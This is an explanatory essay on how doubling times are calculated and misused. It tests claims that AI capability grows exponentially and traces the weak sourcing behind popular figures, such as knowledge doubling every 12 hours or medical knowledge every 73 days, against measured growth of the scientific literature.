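# Doubling times of human knowledge and of computing, and the claim that AI progress is exponential

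## What a doubling time says and how one is calculated

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large at its current rate of growth. Demographers use it for populations and biologists for cells. Writers on science and technology have long quoted doubling times for scientific papers and computer chips, and lately for artificial intelligence, often as proof that AI is on an exponential path. Spelled out, the argument runs:

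1. Human knowledge and computing power double at a steady interval, or at one that keeps shrinking.
2. AI developers build their systems out of knowledge and computing power.
3. Therefore the capability of AI systems grows exponentially.

Each line needs its own evidence. Line 1 requires counting something over time, and somebody has to decide what counts as knowledge. Line 2 is true, but it doesn't specify how much capability a given amount of knowledge or computing produces, so line 3 does not follow. Supporting line 3 requires either a direct measurement of capability or a tested rule for converting knowledge and computing into capability.

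*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading AI models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, and that the length of the tasks AI models complete with 80 per cent success doubles about every seven months. It concludes that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year, and extrapolates to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable in 2030 than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, and growing by a factor of 5,000 takes a little over twelve doublings, or about seven years. But the seven-month figure measures task length, which may not be the same as capability.

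### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows by a fraction r each year, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀(1 + r)^t

To find the doubling time T, set x(T) equal to 2x₀. The starting size cancels, which leaves (1 + r)^T = 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

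The doubling time does not depend on x₀, so an exponentially growing quantity takes as long to go from one million to two million as from one to two.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) estimates that the number of scientific publications has grown by 4.1 per cent a year over the long run. With r = 0.041, ln(1.041) is about 0.0402, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0402, or a little over 17 years. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year. Fivefold growth is an increase of 400 per cent, so r = 4 and T = 0.693 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works well for publications (70 / 4.1 is 17.1) but badly for compute, where it gives two months instead of five.

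Exponential growth can be slow. On its blog, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but, by the formula, takes 70 years to double. According to the same post, computing power grows at 60 per cent a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

In practice nobody observes r directly. With two measurements, x₁ at time t₁ and x₂ at time t₂, the estimate is

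T = (t₂ − t₁) ln 2 / ln(x₂ / x₁)

This will return a doubling time for any two numbers of which the later is larger, whatever happened in between. A quantity that rose in a straight line gets one too. It takes a longer series to check that the percentage rate really stayed constant, and the usual check is to take logarithms:

ln x(t) = ln x₀ + t ln(1 + r)

That is the equation of a straight line in t with slope ln(1 + r). Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends downwards, the doubling time is lengthening. But judging straightness by eye is risky because the scale compresses errors. On a chart that spans a factor of 10,000, a measurement that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only 7.5 per cent of the chart's height.

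### Stock and flow

A stock is the total accumulated so far, such as all the papers in a library, and a flow is the amount added in each period, such as the papers that arrive this year. The two can grow at very different rates.

A library that opens empty and receives 100 papers every year holds 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. Its stock of papers therefore takes one year to double, then two, then four. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the yearly flow of new papers stays constant.

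Now take an archive that already holds 1,000 papers. It receives 10 in the first year, and the yearly intake doubles from then on.

| Year | Papers added | Total at year's end | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 3 | 40 | 1,070 | 4% |
| 5 | 160 | 1,310 | 14% |
| 7 | 640 | 2,270 | 39% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 11,230 | 84% |

The total's growth rate climbs towards 100 per cent a year, the growth rate of the intake, because the original 1,000 papers make up a shrinking share of the archive. A stock with an exponential inflow always ends up growing at the inflow's rate. Meanwhile, the archive's doubling time shrinks every year even though the intake grows at a constant rate, so somebody who tracked only the total would report an acceleration.

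A stock can also grow faster than its inflow at first and then slow towards the inflow's growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock was 100 units at the start of 2025, the industry added 200 units that year and about 74 in 2024. The stock was therefore about 26 units at the start of 2024 and grew nearly 3.9-fold that year. If installations grow 2.7-fold again in 2026, the stock will grow 2.8-fold (ignoring chips that go out of service). Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is faster than its present pace.

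Bornmann and colleagues state that their doubling time is for the cumulative number of publications, so a year that adds 100 papers to an existing 1,000 counts as 10 per cent growth, however many papers came out the year before.

### Curves that look exponential for a while

Growth that feeds on itself usually meets a limit. The logistic curve is the standard description of this: an S-shape that starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Its equation is

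dx/dt = r x (1 − x/K)

where r is now the continuous growth rate at the very start. Dividing by x gives the growth rate at any later moment, r(1 − x/K). At 10 per cent of the ceiling the rate is still 90 per cent of its starting value. It has fallen to half at the turning point, midway up, where the curve stops getting steeper.

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve, starting at 1 per cent of its ceiling and at first doubling every year. After three and a half years it has reached 10 per cent of the ceiling, while an exponential that started at the same level and kept doubling every year would have reached 11 per cent. Even after this tenfold growth, a modest measurement error would hide the difference. After ten years the logistic curve is at 91 per cent of the ceiling and the exponential is at ten times the ceiling.

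*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes forecasting difficult. Early observations reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point. In one example, the growth rate starts to fall only when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The curve is exactly exponential up to that height, so even an infinite number of error-free observations below it could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) likewise finds that the ceiling of the ordinary logistic model cannot be identified from early data.

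Forecasters who fit S-curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers predicted an imminent peak. A peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would end at a cumulative 14 million infections, but the count was at least ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound, at least where the constraint on growth strengthens steadily as the quantity increases.

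There is a similar dispute about AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. METR fitted an exponential to these horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data for models released up to November 2025 and found a turning point on 6 June 2025. The bias just described would put the turning point there, which makes the result suspect. Their curve has a smaller squared error than METR's, 27 against 340, but METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons and so minimised a different error. Ge and colleagues themselves caution against comparing the two directly.

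Their better argument is that an apparent exponential may be several logistic curves multiplied together. In their account, the underlying language models improved and levelled off, and then training in step-by-step reasoning produced further gains. The trend would therefore last only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either curve and still call continued exponential growth plausible. The horizons METR has measured since November 2025 are the obvious test.

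Growth can also depart from the exponential in the other direction. In superexponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lays out the possibilities with the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its current size raised to the power p (Ord writes the exponent as r). With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p between 0 and 1, it is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. With p above 1, the curve is hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date. For p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes ten years, the next takes five, and infinitely many fit into twenty years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will do this. The model would stop matching reality before that date.

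*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) gives an example of hyperbolic growth in which the doubling time is 540 years in the year 1000 and 40 years in the year 2000. Each is half the time remaining until 2080, when the curve would become infinite. The paper advises against ever using doubling times for anything except exponential growth. That seems too strict, because a doubling time can still describe the current growth rate. But it is no basis for a projection unless there is reason to expect that rate to hold.

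Some superexponential curves never reach infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), for which the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. His definition also requires the percentage growth rate to eventually pass every fixed level, not merely to rise. The archive in the table fails that requirement because its growth rate only approaches 100 per cent. A few successively shorter doublings are therefore weak evidence of an explosion. It is hard to tell real acceleration from steady exponential growth early on, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that speed up AI research, treats how early an observer could do so as a separate question.

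### Inputs, outputs and capability

Even a carefully measured exponential may describe the wrong quantity. Researchers and computing power are inputs to AI progress, papers and trained models are outputs, and capability is what a system can do. Using the doubling time of one to infer the growth of another requires a rule that relates them, and exponential growth in the first may not be exponential growth in the second.

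Suppose capability grew as the tenth root of training compute. If compute doubled every five months, capability would still grow exponentially, but it would double only every fifty months. Or suppose that every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points to a test score. Exponential growth in compute would then raise the score in a straight line. Epoch AI's dashboard has figures of both kinds. Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The index gives each model a single number, which Epoch AI estimates from many sets of test tasks. How large an improvement 14 points is depends on how much capability a point represents, which can't be worked out from the growth of compute.

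The forecast of systems 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 depends on a similar substitution, because it extrapolates a 5,000-fold increase in the length of the tasks that a model completes. A model that can finish a hundred-hour task is surely more capable than one limited to one-hour tasks, but it is a hundred times more capable only if capability is defined as task length. Other measures of the same two models would give other multiples.

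Anyone assessing a doubling claim needs to know four things: what was counted (an input, an output or a capability), whether it is a stock or a flow, which years the claim covers, and which other curves the claimant tried. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the doubling time is either under five months or about nine, depending on the years chosen. A good exponential fit is much weaker evidence of exponential growth if nobody checked whether a logistic or a hyperbolic curve fits the same points equally well.

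## The claims that knowledge doubles every year, every 73 days or every 12 hours

The best-known figures for the growth of human knowledge appear together in *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, a short article that David Russell Schilling published on the website Industry Tap in 2013. He credits the American designer Buckminster Fuller with noticing that knowledge doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. Schilling writes that by 2013 it was doubling every 13 months on average, and that, according to IBM, the "internet of things" (everyday devices that exchange data online) would shorten this to 12 hours. A separate doubling time of 73 days is given for medical knowledge, and medical educators were still citing it in 2025.

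Schilling's figures form a single superexponential curve only if they all measure the same thing, and he doesn't specify what was counted for any of them. He gives no source for the 13-month average. The two fields he uses as examples, nanotechnology at two years and clinical knowledge at 18 months, both double more slowly than that average, so other fields would have to double faster, and he names none. The futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted the article under the headline *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours*, although the text below it gives 13 months.

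If knowledge doubled every 13 months, it would grow by 90 per cent a year and about 600-fold in ten years. Everything humanity knew in 2013 would have been less than 0.2 per cent of what it knew in 2023. At 4.1 per cent a year, the long-run rate that Bornmann and colleagues estimated for scientific publications, the total grows only 1.5-fold in ten years. Papers are an imperfect proxy for knowledge, but anyone who claims 600-fold growth has to identify something that grew that much.

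### Fuller's curve and an older series

The early figures are usually attributed to Fuller's *Critical Path* (1981), but this is unconfirmed. The book's index has no entry for a knowledge doubling curve, and its entry for "knowledge" contains only cross-references to headings such as "direct experience" and "metaphysical know-how". The figures may still appear in the book, since an index can miss a passage. But Schilling cites no page for them, and without the passage nobody can check what, if anything, Fuller was counting.

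Fuller was interested in acceleration. His index includes the heading "Accelerating acceleration" and lists a chart, "Profile of Industrial Revolution", of the dates at which chemists isolated the elements. Such a chart does count something, but only a little over a hundred elements are known, so the count could not have gone on doubling for long, and it covers a tiny part of what people know.

Later writers changed the story. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words*, a column for people who design workplace training, dates the curve to 1982 and says IBM added the later part. Carroll (2022), in *23 Trends for 2023*, also gives 1982, but credits Fuller with the 13 months and Ray Kurzweil, another futurist, with the 12 hours. The 13 months is therefore the doubling time for 1982 in one version and for 2013 in the other, although the doubling time is supposed to keep shrinking.

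The American writer Robert Anton Wilson described an older series of the same kind in *Right Where You Are Sitting Now*. He defined all the scientific facts known in AD 1 as "one jesus" and counted two jesuses in 1500, four in 1750 and eight in 1900. *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), a post on the blog Overweening Generalist, dates the later doublings to 1950, 1960, 1967 and 1973, when the total reached 128. It traces the series through Alvin Silverstein's *Conquest of Death*, a popular book of 1979, to *Information in 1985* (Anderla, 1973), a report by the economist Georges Anderla for the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries.

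Anderla wrote eight years before *Critical Path* appeared, so he could have been Fuller's source, but their numbers don't match. The series that Silverstein took from Anderla grows fourfold between 1500 and 1900, while Fuller's doubling every century gives sixteenfold growth. After 1900, the series takes 50 years to double again, while Fuller's doubling time is already down to 25 years by 1945. The two accounts are very unlikely to rest on the same count, since they differ by a factor of four over the same centuries. Silverstein called his starting unit arbitrary.

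Anderla's own measurements were more modest. Marchesi (1977) summarised the report in *Georges Anderla e a informação em 1985*, published in a Brazilian journal of information science. According to this summary, Anderla took it as generally accepted that the volume of scientific information had doubled every 10 to 15 years, or faster in some cases. He found that the output of scientific and technical documents more than quadrupled from 1957 to 1971, growing 10.6 per cent a year, which is a doubling time of just under seven years. He expected output to grow another four- to sixfold between 1970 and 1985, which works out at one doubling every six to seven and a half years.

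Marchesi mentions no series going back to AD 1. The last two steps in Wilson's version, of seven and six years, are close to the rate Anderla measured, so the recent end of the series may well come from Anderla's report. But Anderla's rate is for documents produced per year, while Wilson's jesuses measure a total stock of facts, and nobody could have extended the document counts back to antiquity. Wilson's series may have started from Anderla's report, but these figures are no evidence that Fuller's did.

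### IBM's projection of 11 hours

The 12-hour figure can be traced with more confidence to IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a white paper from the company's services division. IBM warned businesses that they were storing far more data than they could search, and recommended "information lifecycle management", which means deciding early which data to keep and which to delete. IBM sold the hardware, software and consulting for this, and the paper ends with a list of satisfied customers.

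IBM projected that in four years the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. It gave no source or calculation. IBM's next sentence is about the "global stock of digital data", so the projection concerned whatever people keep on disks and servers, such as e-mails, music, photographs, engineering drawings and records of share trades. IBM complained that staff sent the same large attachments to many people at once, which can add many files to the information base without adding any knowledge.

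The projection is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the white paper. IBM estimated that business e-mail was growing by 25 to 30 per cent a year, a doubling time of about three years. One example customer, an American bank, had run into trouble because its stored data doubled every twelve months or more. IBM also judged that the day when data would outgrow any conceivable amount of storage was "probably some time off", although its projection that data would soon double twice a day implied that this was four years away.

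A year has 8,760 hours, so doubling every 11 hours means about 796 doublings a year. To turn this into a power of ten, multiply by the logarithm of 2:

796 × 0.301 ≈ 240

If the information base doubled every 11 hours, it would grow by a factor of about 40,000 in a week and about 10^240 in a year. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. If the data stored in 2007 had started doubling at that rate, bits would have outnumbered those atoms in about three months.

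That calculation needs a figure for the data in storage, and Martin Hilbert and Priscila López supplied one in the journal *Science*. USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), a press release from Hilbert's university, reports their main results. They added up the capacity of digital and analogue devices and found that humanity could store at least 295 exabytes in 2007 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). They also measured how fast the world's capacity to store, communicate and compute information had grown since 1986. The table compares their growth rates with IBM's projection and a similar projection by the makers of the video *Shift Happens*, quoted in BuildingGreen's *We are living in exponential times* (2008).

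| Quantity | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity, 1986–2007 (USC) | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Two-way telecommunications, 1986–2007 (USC) | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Computing capacity, 1986–2007 (USC) | 58% | 18 months |
| "Technical information", predicted for 2010 (BuildingGreen) | about 4 × 10^36-fold | 72 hours |
| "Information base", predicted for 2010 (IBM) | about 10^240-fold | 11 hours |

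The first row includes paper, film and tape, while IBM was writing about digital data. Digital storage grew faster than the total, overtaking analogue storage in 2002 and making up almost 94 per cent of capacity by 2007. If the total grew at its average rate in those five years, digital capacity grew roughly 40 per cent a year and doubled about every two years, so even for digital data IBM's interval is about 1,600 times too short.

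Hilbert and López measured capacity for data, which is even further from knowledge than data itself is. Their figures still give an idea of the doubling times of the fastest-growing quantities that could be called "information", none of which doubled in less than a year.

By 2011 the claim about the information base had become a claim about knowledge. The blogger Jack Dikian (2011), in *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*, reproduced IBM's wording accurately but placed it under the heading "The Knowledge Doubling Curve". The four years in IBM's prediction had already passed. Two years later, Schilling's article again put the event in the future, but changed the interval to 12 hours and attributed it to the internet of things, a phrase IBM had not used in the white paper. Learning Guild moved the date to 2020, and in Carroll's 2022 version it has already happened. Nobody had to withdraw a failed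 prediction, because each new version gave a new date or none.

### Densen's 73 days

The 73-day figure is for medical knowledge and comes from Peter Densen's 2011 paper *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education*, published in the transactions of an American medical society. Densen argued that medical schools needed to redesign their teaching. He wrote that the doubling time of medical knowledge had been 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and was projected to be 0.2 years, or 73 days, in 2020. He gave references for several other figures in the paper but none for these, and did not say who had made the estimates or what they had counted.

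Densen projected that students who started in 2010 would see about three doublings in the seven years it takes at minimum to train as a doctor, and that those who graduated in 2020 would see four. Densen also projected that what students learned in their first three years would be 6 per cent of what was known at the end of the decade. This assumes four doublings in the decade, because four doublings multiply a quantity by 16, and 6 per cent is about one-sixteenth.

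A doubling time of 73 days produces five doublings, or 32-fold growth, in a single year. Both figures can be right only if the doubling time stayed at 3.5 years for almost the whole decade and then dropped to 73 days for the last three months. Suppose it had instead fallen in a straight line, from 3.5 years in 2010 to 0.2 years in 2020. The number of doublings is found by adding up 1/T over the ten years, where T is the doubling time at each moment:

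∫ dt / (3.5 − 0.33t) = ln(3.5 / 0.2) / 0.33 ≈ 8.7

Medical knowledge would then have grown about 400-fold, and what was known in 2010 would have been a quarter of one per cent of the total in 2020. If the doubling time instead fell by a constant percentage each year, there would have been more than sixteen doublings. Densen's 6 per cent therefore corresponds to much slower growth than his 73-day doubling time, yet later writers usually repeat the two figures together.

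Medical knowledge has no agreed unit, but medical papers can be counted. PubMed, the database of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, lists more than 30 million. To double that number in 73 days, researchers would have to publish over 400,000 papers a day. *The augmented physician* (Bouabida, Gomes Chaves and Anane, 2026) puts the real output at thousands of manuscripts a day, including preprints and trial registries. Even at 10,000 a day, adding another 30 million would take more than eight years. Knowledge could grow faster than the number of papers if each paper contributed more than the last. But for knowledge to double every 73 days, the average paper would have to become many times more informative within months, and no one has offered evidence of that.

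The estimate for 2010 also looks doubtful. A doubling time of 3.5 years means growth of 22 per cent a year, more than five times the long-run rate for all scientific publications.

### How the figure spread

Edward Tabor, a physician who had worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, traced the 73-day figure through later publications. He treats it as a case of the "Bellman's Fallacy", the habit of believing something because one has heard it repeatedly. It is named after the Bellman in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, who holds that whatever he tells you three times is true. In August 2023 Tabor searched Google for the doubling time of medical information and found twenty relevant results, nineteen of which gave 73 days. Fourteen of those cited Densen's paper, which contains no evidence for the figure, and the other five cited no source. A reader who saw the figure nineteen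 times might reasonably think it was well established.

Tabor's other example is a 2023 review of AI in American health care by Sahni and Carrus in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They cited Densen as saying that medical knowledge doubled in less than 75 days in 2010, but Densen had given 3.5 years for 2010 and projected 73 days for 2020. They also wrote that what students learn in their first three years "today" would be only 6 per cent of medical information by the time they graduate, whereas Densen's 6 per cent was for the end of the decade.

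The 73-day figure was still in use after Tabor's criticism. In *Precision education*, Coates (2025) argues for using AI to help tailor teaching to each medical student, and opens with the claim that the doubling time fell from 50 years in 1950 to about 73 days in 2021. One of her two references is Densen, who projected the 73-day figure for 2020. Coates presents his projection as an observation and dates it a year later.

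Bouabida and colleagues handle the figures more carefully, though they too repeat the doubling times of 50, 7 and 3.5 years and add that the literature is "often described as doubling within months". They apply the numbers to the volume of indexed medical information, which they distinguish from validated clinical knowledge. They say most of the growth is at the edges of practice, in refinements within subspecialties, exploratory findings and studies of uneven quality, while the principles for treating common conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes stay stable for long periods. This sensible distinction removes the most implausible part of the claim, that doctors' knowledge goes out of date every few months. But Densen wrote about medical knowledge, and relabelling his figures does not make them estimates of indexed information. A claim about indexed information is also easier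 to check, since anyone can count the papers in an index, and at thousands a day they do not double within months.

### More papers than anyone can read

None of these objections changes the fact that clinicians have too much to read. Suppose medical researchers publish 3,000 papers a day. Even a doctor who reads ten a day reads only one in 300, and that would still be true if output stopped growing tomorrow. The number of papers is enough to explain the problem, without a short doubling time. The problem isn't new either. In Marchesi's summary, Anderla estimated that scientists of all kinds published around two million documents in 1970, or several thousand a day.

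The volume of new research matters for patients too. Bouabida and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that validated evidence may take more than a decade to be used consistently in care. They also cite a study at four hospital trusts in northern England, where most emergency physicians considered information overload a serious and worsening problem. But the causes in that study included heavy e-mail traffic, the expectation of constant availability and dense communication between teams. Research papers are only part of what overloads doctors, and perhaps a small part in emergency departments.

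The same goes for the help AI can give. One of the studies that Bouabida and colleagues cite followed 263 physicians who started using an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from the conversation with the patient. After 30 days, the share with burnout had fallen from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. This is encouraging, but the scribe helps with paperwork rather than reading research, and its usefulness doesn't depend on how fast the medical literature doubles.

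Densen's proposal does not depend on the 73-day figure either. He wanted medical schools to stop adding material to the curriculum and to organise it around a limited set of disease mechanisms, such as inflammation and restricted blood supply, which students would revisit in greater depth each time. He reasoned that the body can respond to injury in only a finite number of ways, however many papers researchers write about them.

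## The growth of the scientific literature since the seventeenth century

Scientific papers are much easier to count than knowledge. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, produced the counts that researchers have tested ever since. In the late 1940s, when he was teaching mathematics in Singapore, he kept the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while his college built a library. According to Discover's *The Science of Science*, he stacked the volumes by decade, starting with 1665, and saw that the heights of the stacks rose exponentially.

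### Price's counts

Price soon moved from measuring stacks of journals to counting papers. *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951) counted everything listed since the start of 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of short summaries of new physics papers. From 1920 to 1937 the total grew very nearly exponentially, doubling every ten or eleven years. With a doubling time of 11 years, each year's new papers equal about a sixteenth of the existing total (11 / ln 2 ≈ 16), so physicists working at that year's pace could have written the entire total in about sixteen years.

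He gave every paper equal weight. He argued that this is harmless as long as the mix of important and trivial papers stays the same. He thought this was true of his period but doubted it for earlier dates. Outstanding discoveries by individuals did not visibly change the curve.

His other count covered a single specialty, the mathematical theory of determinants and matrices. Up to 1880 the total number of papers followed

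N = e^(n/17)

where n is the number of years since 1760. The doubling time is 17 ln 2, or 11.8 years. Around 1880 the curve turned into a straight line, and from then on mathematicians added papers at a roughly constant pace. Price considered whether his bibliographies had simply become less complete, but thought this unlikely to explain such a long straight stretch. He suggested that a field grows exponentially while it attracts new researchers at a rate proportional to its activity, and linearly once the number of researchers stops rising. The literature as a whole can then stay exponential only if new fields keep opening, much as Ge and colleagues argue that the trend in AI depends on new breakthroughs.

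Price concluded in 1961 that the number of journals had doubled every 15 years, growing tenfold every half-century, according to *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013). In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he widened the doubling time to 10 to 15 years, the range people still quote. Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price called this pattern a "fundamental law" and believed it had held since the early eighteenth century.

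Over 300 years, a quantity that doubles every 15 years grows about a million-fold, while one that doubles every 10 years grows about a billion-fold. *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) puts the growth since Newton's time at a little under a million-fold, which fits a doubling time of about 15 years. The doubling time of ten or eleven years from *Physics Abstracts* covers only physics between the wars. Estimates also depend on which papers are counted, and a review of Price's work in The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of twenty years for very good work alone.

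### Why exponential, and why not for ever

Price's 1965 explanation was that old papers breed new ones. He estimated that the average paper receives one citation a year, every year after it appears, and that a new paper takes about 12 citations to make. Dividing one by the other gives the growth rate:

new papers per existing paper = 1/12 ≈ 8% a year

Price's explanation is closer to an accounting identity than a cause. Every reference in a new paper is also a citation of an older one, so the number of new papers always equals the total citations older papers receive from them divided by the average number of references per new paper. This would be true even if science were shrinking. It implies exponential growth only if the average number of citations per older paper and the average number of references per new paper both stay constant, and Price gave no reason why they must. It also gives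 a doubling time of nine years, which is shorter than Price's own range.

His earlier explanation, that the literature grows because the number of researchers grows, has better support. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for the growing number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that output per scientist had not risen overall and had mostly declined.

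Price's book argued that if papers depend on people, the number of papers has a ceiling. A forum comment, *it's only a temporary extension before the exponential starts stagnating*, quotes his calculation that another hundredfold increase would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, which put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away. (A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 66 to 100 years at his rates.) In their foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield stress that Price cared less about the exponential growth than about its logistic character, and that he wanted governments to plan for saturation.

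In 1965 Price believed that the numbers of papers and researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling further behind the old trend since about 1950. He wrote that the transition from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times whatever the ceiling, so he expected a "virtual breakdown" 30 to 45 years after it began, between 1980 and 1995. On a logistic curve, growth from 10 to 50 per cent of the ceiling takes roughly three doubling times, and growth from 50 to 90 per cent takes as long again. He made an exception for the world as a whole, because growth in developing countries might maintain the usual doubling time.

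Studies of individual fields give Price's S-curve limited support. In *Revisiting De Solla Price*, Teli and Dutta (2020) collected 198 studies, published between 1913 and 2018, of how the literature of a subject had grown. Of the growth patterns, 35 per cent were exponential, 31 per cent irregular, 15 per cent logistic and 9 per cent linear. Teli and Dutta add the exponential and logistic cases together and conclude that about half follow Price's theory. But only the logistic cases are evidence that growth levels off. Some of the exponential fields may have flattened later, since the early part of a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential one.

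### Counting references instead of papers

Price's doubling time was roughly constant, but Bornmann and Mutz (2015) found a growth rate that tripled twice. Their study is earlier than the one that gave the 4.1 per cent used so far, although both have the main title *Growth rates of modern science*.

No database in 2015 went back to the seventeenth century, so Lutz Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz used citations to estimate how the literature had grown. They took 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, and sorted the 756 million references in them by the year the cited work was published. If recent papers cite more works from 1900 than from 1800, that suggests researchers published more in 1900.

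They then used segmented regression, which fits connected straight lines to the logarithms of the counts and estimates the slope of each line and the years where the slope changes. References grew by 0.45 per cent a year up to 1753, then by 2.35 per cent up to 1926 and by 8.13 per cent up to 2000. The doubling time fell from 156 years to 30 and then to about 9. After 2000 the count drops, because many of the citing papers appeared too early to cite works from those years. In the abstract they report growth of 8 to 9 per cent "to 2012", but in the main analysis the fast segment ends in 2000.

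Taken at face value, this is superexponential growth, and the best scholarly support for the idea that knowledge doubles at ever shorter intervals. But references measure two things at once. The number of references to a given year is the number of works published that year multiplied by how often recent authors cite each of them. The growth factors multiply as well:

growth factor of references = growth factor of publications × growth factor of citations per publication

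Authors lose interest in older work, which Bornmann and Mutz call ageing. Citations per publication therefore rise towards the present, and the references grow faster than the publications did. When Bornmann and Mutz counted publications directly, from 1980 to 2012, they found growth of only 2.96 per cent a year, a doubling time of nearly 24 years. If authors cite each publication 5 per cent more for every year by which it is more recent, 2.96 per cent growth in publications becomes 8.13 per cent growth in references (1.0296 × 1.050 ≈ 1.081). The bias would be much smaller under Price's model, in which old papers collect one citation a year regardless of age. Bornmann and Mutz accept that ageing inflates their rate, but they also suspect that the Web of Science covers only a small part of what researchers publish, which would make 2.96 per cent too low.

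Ageing may even have produced part of the acceleration. As a check, Bornmann and Mutz repeated the analysis using only citing papers from 2012. The fast segment now began in 1942 instead of 1926, and each date has a standard error of about one year. If the break were purely an event in the history of science, its date shouldn't depend on when the citing papers were published. We would expect the break to move forward with the citing papers if authors' interest in past work falls steeply over the first seventy years or so and then levels off because a few classics continue to attract citations. The Second World War also disturbs the series around those years, so the two fits alone can't settle this.

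### Counting publications in four databases

In their later study, Bornmann and colleagues could count early publications directly. They combined the Web of Science with Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions, which has records from 1665. They took the cumulative total for each year up to 2018 and fitted all four series in one statistical model, with a separate level and slope for each database. A single exponential gave growth of 4.10 per cent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years. At that rate, the literature takes about forty times as long to double as the training compute of leading language models.

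Four joined segments fitted much better than one. The table sets them beside the results of the 2015 study.

| What was counted | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| References, by year of the cited work | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 156 years |
| | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 30 years |
| | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 8.9 years |
| Publications per year, Web of Science | 1980–2012 | 2.96% | 23.7 years |
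| Cumulative publications, four databases | to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| | 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

In the four-database count, the doubling time shortened, lengthened and shortened again. The literature grew at least as fast during the nineteenth century (5.62 per cent) as it has since 1952 (5.08 per cent). The difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, combining those that the paper's supplement gives for the two slopes, so the two periods may have had the same rate. These changes are unlike both Fuller's steadily shrinking doubling times and the fall to 73 days that Densen projected for medicine.

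Bornmann and colleagues match the segments to early physics and the first steam engines, the Industrial Revolution, a period of depressions and two world wars, and the post-war expansion. The dates fit well enough, with standard errors of about three years for the 1952 break and almost six for the 1881 break. But the model only estimates when the growth rate changed. The researchers added the historical labels afterwards, and they say they did not test why the rates differ.

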